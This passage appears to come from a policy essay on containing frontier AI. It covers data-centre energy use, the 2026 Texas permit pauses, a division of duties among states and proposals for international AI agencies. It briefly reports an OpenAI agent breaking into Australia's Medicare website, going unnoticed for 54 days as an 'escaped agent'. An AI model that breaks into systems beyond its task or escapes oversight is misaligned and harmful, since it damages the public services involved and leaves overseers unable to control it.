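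A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery who hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. In *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023), Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere tested how assemblies affect people who don't take part in them. In their experiment, 3,102 people in Belgium read about a decision that politicians made either in the usual way or after advice from an assembly. Political support was higher when the government fully adopted the assembly's recommendations, but when it did not adopt them, support was lower than under the usual procedure.

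In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate assembly of 150 citizens "without a filter", but the government weakened or rejected some of them. In 2021 the members rated its response 3.3 out of 10 on average. An assembly on AI could usefully consider whether users of powerful models should have to prove their identity, since the answer depends on how people value privacy and safety. It could not determine whether a model is dangerous. The Belgian experiment suggests that a government should ask for an assembly's advice only if it is prepared to follow most of it.

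## Climate stress and the electricity demand of AI

In Suleyman's account, a warming climate is the third pressure that leaves governments less able to contain a technology. The idea combines the claims that disasters take money and officials away from regulation, that data centres add to the demand for power and water, and that governments hesitate to restrain AI because they hope it will help them deal with climate change.

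### What disasters do to a government

Extreme weather costs governments money in the year it happens and long afterwards. *The Impact of Extreme Weather Events on Budget Balances* (Eliza Lis and Christiane Nickel, 2010) found that large weather disasters worsened public budgets by 0.23 to 1.1 per cent of GDP, depending on the group of countries. *Local Public Finance Dynamics and Hurricane Shocks* (Rhiannon Jerch, Matthew Kahn and Gary Lin, 2023) found that ten years after a major hurricane, American local governments' revenues were about 7 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been.

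Poorer states lose more to extreme weather. The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate in Africa 2023* estimates that many African countries divert up to 9 per cent of their budgets to dealing with it. In Kenya, even 1 per cent of the budget would be about 43 billion shillings, or 16 times the $20 million yearly cost of the model-testing programme considered earlier.

Heat also affects inspectors. *Effects of Environmental Stressors on Daily Governance* (Nick Obradovich, Dustin Tingley and Iyad Rahwan, 2018) used American records of more than 4 million food-safety inspections and 70 million police stops. On very hot days, officials carried out fewer of both, while food-safety violations and fatal crashes became more common.

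Political attention is limited too. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 disasters worldwide. The US government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with another big news story, such as the Olympic Games. A flood could presumably push AI off a cabinet's agenda in the same way.

None of these studies concerns AI regulation, and some of their findings apply to it better than others. An AI regulator employs a few dozen specialists who work in offices, so heat will not stop their work as it stops a restaurant inspector's. A disaster is more likely to occupy ministers and the emergency and cybersecurity staff who would also respond to an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. The United States and China can usually borrow to cover the costs of a disaster, so climate shocks probably weaken regulation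 most in the countries that already have the least control over frontier AI.

### Electricity, water and prices

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of global electricity use, and 485 TWh in 2025. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. The 2025 figure is equivalent to an average demand of 55 gigawatts. Both figures cover all data centres, including those that stream films or process bank payments, but AI accounts for much of the recent growth.

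In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA projected that data centres would use about 945 TWh in 2030, just under 3 per cent of world electricity. Their use would have to grow by about 14 per cent a year from its 2025 level to reach that figure. It grew by 17 per cent in 2025, and at that rate it would reach about 1,060 TWh by 2030. Forecasts for 2035 are much less certain. The IEA's scenarios range from about 700 to 1,700 TWh, depending on how quickly companies adopt AI, how efficient the hardware becomes and whether grids can keep up.

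Data centres can place a heavy burden on local resources even when their share of global use is small. They used 22 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. The city had sued a newspaper to keep that figure secret and dropped the case only after a year.

The evidence on how data centres affect electricity prices is mixed. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, holds auctions to pay power plants to be available, and customers cover the cost through their bills. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost for 2025/26 to data centres. But a team led by Ryan Wiser at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that prices had generally risen less in the US states where demand grew fastest, because more users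 shared the grid's fixed costs. Data centres can therefore raise or lower a household's bill, depending on who pays for new lines and whether new power plants are built in time.

Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI and its partners are building the Stargate campus, shows how a project can benefit some local people and harm others. Kern (2026) reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that the city's sales-tax revenue was up 34 per cent on the previous year but that rents had risen by nearly 50 per cent. Representatives of Oracle, which leases the buildings and supplies their computing power to OpenAI, promised 1,000 long-term jobs, but the Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run the campus at about 100.

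### The argument from stagnation

Suleyman and Bhaskar argue in *The Coming Wave* that a lasting halt to new technology would lead to its own kind of disaster. Modern societies have promised their citizens rising living standards, and many now face shrinking workforces, scarce materials and a changing climate. The book cites earlier civilisations that collapsed when they reached the limits of what they could produce.

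The argument that AI can cut emissions gives a government a respectable reason to regulate AI developers lightly. The IEA estimated that wide use of existing AI applications, for example in running factories and power grids, could cut energy-related emissions by about 5 per cent in 2035. That reduction would be larger than the emissions from data centres, but the IEA stressed that such wide use is not guaranteed.

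But containing frontier AI does not mean stopping all AI, and much of the AI that helps with climate change is specialised and small. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, described in *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (2023), beat the leading conventional forecasting system on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. DeepMind trained it in about four weeks on 32 chips. Even at full speed throughout, those chips would have done about 2 × 10^22 operations, less than a four-hundredth of the European threshold for systemic risk. *Global Prediction of Extreme Floods in Ungauged Watersheds* (2024) describes another specialised model, whose five-day forecasts of river floods are about as reliable as the main existing global system's same-day estimates. It works on rivers without gauges, including many in Africa. No frontier law discussed so far would have stopped either project.

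Defenders of the stagnation argument can answer that a general model might speed up research in every field at once, including batteries and new materials. If so, a permanent cap on frontier training could prevent much of that progress. A delay of a few months for testing would do far less harm, since climate policy works over decades.

Climate is probably a secondary motive. In his 2023 essay, Suleyman attributes states' desire to be at the technological frontier to national pride, security and survival.

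### The Texas pause

Texas has at least 335 data centres, more than any state except Virginia, according to WTOP's *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026). Bickerton's *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans* (2026) cites a CNN report that a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States is due to go to Texas. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates a separate grid that covers most of the state. By August 2026, more than 1,800 projects, about 90 per cent of them data centres, had asked ERCOT for a total of 474 gigawatts. Demand on the grid reached a record 91 gigawatts on 22 July, according to Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026).

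Much of that demand may never appear. The chairman of the state's utility commission said in June that a lot of it would not come to Texas, and a 2025 law requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state. In September ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects, needing 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier. Even those projects alone would add demand equal to almost three-quarters of the record peak.

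State officials also knew little about the applicants. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the commission had asked 377 data-centre companies how much water and power they used, and 28 replied. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection. Developers had to disclose their tax breaks, owners, power sources and water use. In September Abbott added a second pause, on environmental permits. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* warns against confusing the two pauses.

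| | Grid pause | Permit pause |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 3 August | 21 September |
| What it stopped | Approvals to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more | State environmental permits, such as those for air pollution |
| What it left out | Sites with their own power plants; El Paso and other areas outside ERCOT; sites already running | Sites that already had their permits |
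| Position in early December | No public sign that it had ended | Ended on 16 November |

The permit pause was incomplete from the start. In October two campaign groups identified 35 permitting actions that regulators had taken after Abbott's order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*). An automated filing system had kept approving applications. The state's environmental agency shut it down and suspended 17 construction permits (Tom's Hardware, *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*).

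On 3 November Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to halt approvals until the legislature passed new rules. Ten days later his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information on how the projects would affect communities, and the agency resumed issuing permits. The audit was not complete: ERCOT had answers from 93 per cent of 465 projects, but many were thin. ABC13's *TCEQ resumes data center permits before ordered review is completed* reports that 70 per cent of medium-sized projects could not answer the questions about community impact.

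The first new permit apparently went to a $24 billion SpaceX data centre with its own gas-fired power. Other developers hurried to get approvals before Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027. Energy News Beat reports in *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* that she has said she does not think she can stop projects that are already approved. Announcing a restriction months in advance gave companies a reason to build sooner. ERCOT's reports were due on 10 December, and the utility commission planned to discuss them a week later.

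### What opponents of data centres object to

Abbott acted as opposition was growing quickly across the country. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adult US citizens, conducted mostly online between 16 June and 19 July and weighted to match the population. Sixty-one per cent opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49 per cent in February and March, while 14 per cent supported them. The margin of error was 3.5 percentage points. If the earlier survey was about as precise, the margin for the change is about 5 points, so the 12-point rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

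Opinions of AI itself hardly changed. In both surveys 39 per cent expected it to harm the country over the next ten years, and 68 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Heavy AI users were more hopeful about the technology but opposed local data centres about as much as everyone else. The interviews ended just before OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face breach became public, so the survey cannot show how that affected opinion.

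Other polls also show that most Americans do not want a data centre nearby. In a Gallup survey, 71 per cent opposed one in their area. Half of the opponents mentioned water, electricity or other resources, and only 14 per cent mentioned dislike or distrust of AI, according to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*. A developer that paid for its own power and used little water might therefore win over many opponents without making its models any safer.

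### Containment or relocation

AI chips need buildings and electricity, so a government that limits land or power could in principle limit training. But a freeze on new sites would only slow the growth of AI, without stopping the next dangerous model, because developers could train it in existing buildings. The Texas pause did not apply to buildings that already had power. In September Oracle reported the delivery of six of the Abilene campus's eight buildings, which the research group Epoch AI equates to 618 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that 100,000 chips need 130 to 180 megawatts, so the six buildings could run roughly 340,000 to 480,000 chips. Working together at the rate assumed earlier for Nvidia's older chips, they could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in seven to ten days.

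It would also push developers towards power plants of their own. Chevron is building one for Microsoft in Texas that needs no grid connection. Most such plants burn gas, so a rule meant to protect the grid can increase emissions.

Companies can also build in another US state, though their options are narrowing. New York has imposed a one-year ban on data centres larger than 50 megawatts. Legislators in New Mexico, which borders Texas, are drafting a moratorium that could last 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Suppose Texas blocked all the AI construction planned there, a quarter of the national total, and companies moved four-fifths of it to other states. The national total would fall by only 5 per cent.

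The Texas audit may do more for containment through the information it collects. Neither the state nor the federal government has a database of data centres. In November, the utility commission's staff proposed a standard grid contract that would require large users to report their energy and water use and let officials audit them. Those records would help an inspector find large clusters of chips, but the proposal would not require the owners to disclose what they were training.

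When developers build in another country instead, the first government loses even that access. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of the land and electricity they used, and began approving a limited number again in 2022. Developers turned to Johor, across the strait in Malaysia. Johor had very little data-centre capacity in 2021, but three years later it had more than a gigawatt built, under construction or planned. Malaysia is now one of the places where American officials are trying to find out who is using restricted chips.

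## How unequal states could share the work

The United States can stop a shipment of chips or switch off an American company's model, but it could not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3. Kenya could do none of this. Some containment tasks therefore need several states to act together, while others need only one state that is able and willing. The economist Scott Barrett offers a way to tell the two kinds apart.

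### Weakest links and single best efforts

Barrett studies global public goods, which benefit every country, including those that do not pay for them. Each government is tempted to leave the cost to others, and there is no world government to make it contribute. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* explains that how much this matters depends on how many countries have to act. If a huge asteroid were heading for the Earth, one country could deflect it and would gain enough to justify paying for the whole mission. Eradicating smallpox, whose last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977, required every country's cooperation, and a single failure could have undone the rest. Climate change is harder than either because the outcome depends on the total emissions of all countries.

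Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* calls these goods single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts. It adds a fourth type, mutual restraint, in which states agree on what none of them should do. Containing frontier AI involves all four.

| Task | Type | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing the release of a dangerous model | Mutual restraint, with one defection enough to fail | Every state whose developers hold such a model |
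| Testing a model | Single best effort | One capable institute, if others trust its results |
| Sharing a warning | Weakest link | Whichever state learns of the danger first |
| Writing a software repair | Single best effort | The software's maker |
| Installing the repair | Aggregate effort | Everyone who runs the software |

Warnings fail easily because the only state that knows of a danger may prefer to keep quiet. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) recalls that Chinese authorities hid an outbreak of SARS, a lung disease, which then spread around the world within weeks. They broke no international rule, because the health regulations of the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Australia had a similar gap in 2026, when no law required OpenAI to report what its agent had done to the Medicare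 website.

Testing looks easier because one rich state may find it worth paying for alone, but that state will test for the dangers it faces itself. Barrett cites a finding that in 2000 only 10 per cent of the world's medical research money went to the 90 per cent of the disease burden that fell on the poorest people. British testers similarly have good reason to check whether a model can attack the Chrome browser, but little reason to check whether it can attack an old payroll system in a Kenyan county office.

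Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book, notes that weakest-link goods give every nation a reason to help the others become stable. By the same reasoning, wealthy countries could treat the salaries of data-centre inspectors in Nairobi or Johor as a security expense.

### Duties by role

A sensible division would give each state the work that its position makes easy. Some states have more than one role. The United States, for example, supplies chips, trains frontier models and hosts large data centres.

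| Role | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Makes advanced chips or the machines and materials for them | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands | Keep a shared register of chips, backed by location checks; publish the conditions for exports |
| Developer state | United States, China | Require notice of large training runs, secure weights and tests before release; warn other states |
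| Hosts large data centres | Malaysia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Record who uses the chips; compare chip numbers with electricity use; admit inspectors |
| Only uses AI | Kenya and most other countries | Name an office that can receive warnings at any hour; install repairs; police harmful uses |

Developer states have the heaviest duties because only they can act on a model before its weights leave the company. Woodward and Rogoyski also want them to publish their criteria for restricting a model. Cybersecurity agencies, operators of vital services and incident responders in allied countries should keep their access during a restriction. Developers that disclose incidents should have some protection from liability. The American order of June 2026 had no published criteria and, at first, no exception for allies.

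Woodward and Rogoyski want states without frontier developers to prepare for losing access to a model. They recommend that organisations have at least two suppliers, preferably in different developer states, keep an open-weight model stored in their own country, and practise switching to it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, one such open-weight model. At the rent assumed earlier, $3 per chip per hour, that would cost about $1.7 million a year. Eight small states sharing the chips equally would each pay about $210,000 a year.

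Someone also has to pay for the duties of poorer states. Barrett argues that differences between countries can make a public good easier to supply, because the countries that gain most can compensate the others, as donors to the Montreal Protocol's fund have done. A 0.1 per cent levy on one developer with annual sales of $20 billion would raise $20 million a year, enough to cover a testing programme near the bottom of Woodward and Rogoyski's cost range.

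### One dangerous model, from training to repair

Suppose an American company trains a closed model in a Malaysian data centre. Governments have agreed in advance that a model is dangerous if it completes the simulated attack on a company network in more than eight of ten attempts. Kimi K3 completed it once, and the best closed models in the same assessment completed it six or seven times. The new model completes it nine times. The threshold and the timetable are invented, and several of the duties below do not exist yet.

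1. Before training, the company notifies the US government of the run. Malaysian inspectors check that the site's chips and electricity use match what its owner has declared.
2. On day 0 the company discovers the result and reports it. The American testing centre examines the model with its safeguards switched off, and the British institute repeats the tests. Two sets of results are harder for a rival government to dismiss as a pretext.
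3. On day 14 the US government sends out warnings. Each software maker receives details of the flaws in its own products. China learns through a direct channel that a model has crossed the threshold, but not how. Every other government learns when to expect urgent updates.
4. On the same day the US government delays general release for 90 days under published criteria. Software makers and national cybersecurity teams, including those of poorer states, get supervised access. Malaysia has the data centre's security checked again.
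5. Over the next 90 days, software makers repair the flaws. A regional team, paid for by the levy, uses the model to search Kenyan government systems and disconnects those too old to repair.
6. On day 104 the restriction ends, unless the testers can show that it still protects someone.

If open models lag closed ones by four months, attackers can download an open equivalent of a new closed model on about day 120. A Kenyan ministry that hears about the model on day 14 has about 106 days to prepare, compared with 16 if it hears only when the restriction ends on day 104.

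Warning China is the most awkward step because it reveals to a competitor that a capability is within reach, which may encourage Chinese developers to pursue it. But without the warning, Chinese regulators have less reason to examine their own companies' next models before the weights go online. The fourth step would also have to be different for a Chinese open-weight model that crossed the same threshold. China would have to delay the release of the weights, because nobody can supervise access to a file that anyone can download.

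### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out four institutions that could make this kind of cooperation routine. They all depend on control of computing power.

- Domestic regulation. Companies would notify a regulator before a large training run and later have to submit a risk assessment, which could develop into a requirement for permission. Data centres would report how customers use their chips, and regulators could block a release after independent tests.
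- An International AI Agency. Like the IAEA, it would set common standards, monitor whether members met them, and help members benefit from the technology. It could grow out of the network of national AI institutes, beginning with checks on published documents and moving to on-site inspections last.
- A Secure Chips Agreement. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would support the agency's inspections with trade rules. Members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.
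- An allied partnership. The United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together at a few heavily guarded sites.

Belfield's plan gives states a material reason to join, which most proposals for global AI rules do not. Developers need each new generation of chips to stay competitive, so a country cannot escape the agreement by stockpiling chips. He estimates that only about one in 400,000 chips is relevant, and that reports from six companies would be enough to start a register.

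The incentive works only if the chip-making states keep their promises. The American diffusion framework of January 2025 also offered some countries more chips in return for security commitments, and Washington abandoned it within four months. A government that opened its data centres to inspectors would want a guarantee that the next American president could not cancel its supply of chips.

Belfield compares the allied partnership with private and national projects on seven criteria. He ranks the partnership first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. His model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies and which he concedes is notorious for delays and overspending. Merging several developers into one would leave fewer places from which a dangerous model could leak. It would also give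 one military alliance control of the technology, and China could take that as a reason to race harder. Belfield considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable.

### A stability board for AI

Bremmer and Suleyman model one of their three proposed bodies, the Geotechnology Stability Board, on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the banking crisis. Central banks, finance ministries and regulators use the financial board to look for weaknesses that could spread from one country to another. It also lists the banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, and regulators make those banks hold extra capital.

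The AI board would bring together national authorities, pool their experts and coordinate the response to a crisis. It would deal directly with the largest developers, so a company could not avoid oversight by moving its headquarters. This arrangement would suit sharing warnings and repairing software. When an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare website, such a board could have given the company one place to report the break-in and the Australian government a known source of warnings.

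Bremmer and Suleyman also want the AI board to take down dangerous open models, or to direct national authorities to do so. The financial board has no comparable power, because its decisions do not legally bind its members. It works because financial regulators can already give orders to banks in their own countries. Most of the national authorities that would sit on an AI board have no such power over frontier developers, so the board would have little to coordinate until more countries passed laws like the one Australia plans.

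*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a governance organisation to set standards, but warns that reliable standards may be hard to write while AI changes so quickly. Governments may also not adopt them if they disagree about the risks.

### Verification, unequal rights and defection

Inspectors could check compliance with a treaty limiting AI at data centres that a state has declared. Belfield suggests that they examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with their monitoring features. If the owner of 100,000 chips had tampered with 1 per cent of them, an inspector who checked 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is therefore too pessimistic about declared sites. It argues that such treaties would fail because no global authority could enforce them and nobody could verify compliance, and that developers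 could easily get around any monitoring of electricity use. Random chip inspections would not reveal undeclared sites, however, so intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would have to find those.

Governments may refuse even inspections that would work. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control during the Cold War, and that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. The IAEA's members took thirteen years after its founding to agree on a model for inspections. At that pace, the members of an AI agency founded in 2027 would agree on an inspection model in about 2040.

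Unequal rights would make agreement even harder. Belfield accepts that critics could say his chip agreement is as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and thinks the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent limits on their imports. A Kenyan government might have to admit inspectors to Olkaria without gaining any say over a laboratory in San Francisco. Developer states could partly address this complaint by accepting the same inspections and giving user states a vote on standards and guaranteed access to models, but the inequality would remain because developer states would still own the chips and the models.

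*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a conflict between controlling advanced AI and respecting every country's sovereignty. It recommends that the United States develop working rules at home first, and predicts that private governance bodies will operate across borders more easily than governments. Rules that work at home would give American negotiators something to offer. But private bodies have no power to seize chips or prosecute thieves, and the companies they supervise may be able to choose a more lenient body.

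A state that joins an agreement may also cheat. Barrett explains that a threat of punishment deters cheating only if the punishment is severe and the other members would be better off carrying it out. Two countries that share a polluted lake can each promise to clean up as long as the other does. The threat to resume polluting is credible because neither wants to clean up alone. When an agreement has many members, the threat is often not credible, because punishing one defector can hurt all the others. After the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, other countries implemented it anyway.

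An agreement between the United States and China would resemble an agreement not to pollute a shared lake, since each side would readily resume training if the other did. But a polluted lake shows that someone is cheating, whereas a secret training run might remain hidden until the model was finished. Because the two countries' best models are only months apart, the side that kept its promise could fall behind before it discovered the cheating.

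*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes to discourage cheating by continuously scoring each state's participation and compliance, so that violations would damage its reputation. A poor score might embarrass a country that wants investment or foreign partners, but it is unlikely to deter one that expects a decisive military advantage.

### Do only a few states need to agree?

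Supporters of international limits can reply that most of the world's roughly 190 states do not matter for frontier training. Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, and the chip supply chain depends on the United States and four of its partners. By Barrett's reasoning, a small group is also better able to punish cheats.

The group has to include China, though. Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely, because of the rivalry with the United States, Chinese anger over chip controls and American fears of espionage. Such an agency could improve safety among its members. But if Chinese developers match a capability within three to eight months and then publish the weights, restraint by everyone else delays its spread by only that long.

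Even an agreement that included China would weaken over time. Suppose the first model with a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train, and better methods then reduce the computing needed for the same capability by a factor of 3 to 6 every year.

| Years after the first run | Cost if computing needs fall 3 times a year | Cost if they fall 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $333 million | $167 million |
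| 2 | $111 million | $28 million |
| 3 | $37 million | $5 million |

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The rate of improvement stays constant, and the better methods become known outside the leading companies.
- The cost of a run is proportional to the computing it uses, and chips keep the same price. Cheaper hardware would bring the figures down further.
- The new developer can obtain the chips and knows how to use them.
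- Salaries, data and failed experiments are left out. Woodward and Rogoyski put research staff alone at a quarter to a half of a frontier model's development cost.

The slower rate has better support than the factor of 6, which represents unusually fast progress. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that computing needs halve about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. At that rate, the run would cost $125 million after two years and $44 million after three. They also say that a developer in 2026 could spend less than $10 million to replicate a model that cost tens of millions to train in 2023.

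At the start of the third year, the capability would cost $111 million, which many governments and large companies could afford. At $5 million, it would cost little more than the computing project at the University of Cape Town. A few states acting together could therefore hold back a new capability for perhaps two or three years, but not permanently. That would still be several times longer than the present lag between closed and open models, and long enough to repair a great deal of software.

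Belfield expects compute thresholds to rise over time so that they cover only a few frontier systems. But to keep covering the same capability, the thresholds would have to fall, and regulators would have to watch many more developers, most of them harmless. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals become much less attractive if training methods improve greatly.

### What exists in December 2026

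In late September 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the two developer states, the United States and China, announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage defines an incident, so an official in either capital could decide that an escaped agent did not count as one.

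On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he linked the dialogue to the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen later that month and said it was meant to prevent misunderstandings. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. The dialogue could help with warnings and testing, but neither government has agreed to hold back a model.

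In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the nearest equivalent to the scientific body that Bremmer and Suleyman proposed, an independent panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI every year. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. All member states can take part in the dialogue, including Kenya, which has no seat in talks between the United States and China. But the panel has no inspectors, and the resolution that created both bodies limits them to non-military AI.

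National AI institutes formed a network in November 2024. Its founding members included Britain, the United States, South Korea, Australia and Kenya. In one joint exercise, members tested how models behaved in ten languages, including Swahili, work that a British or American institute might not do alone. The network has no authority over developers, and China was not a founding member.

Some developers have asked for more than governments have offered. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown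 was unnecessary.

Evaluators inside a company could notice an escaped agent much sooner than the 54 days OpenAI took in the Medicare breach. They would still need permission to tell a foreign government what they saw. Coordinating the pace of development is harder, because competitors that agree to delay their products may break competition law. A government would have to authorise the agreement, and companies outside it could keep training.
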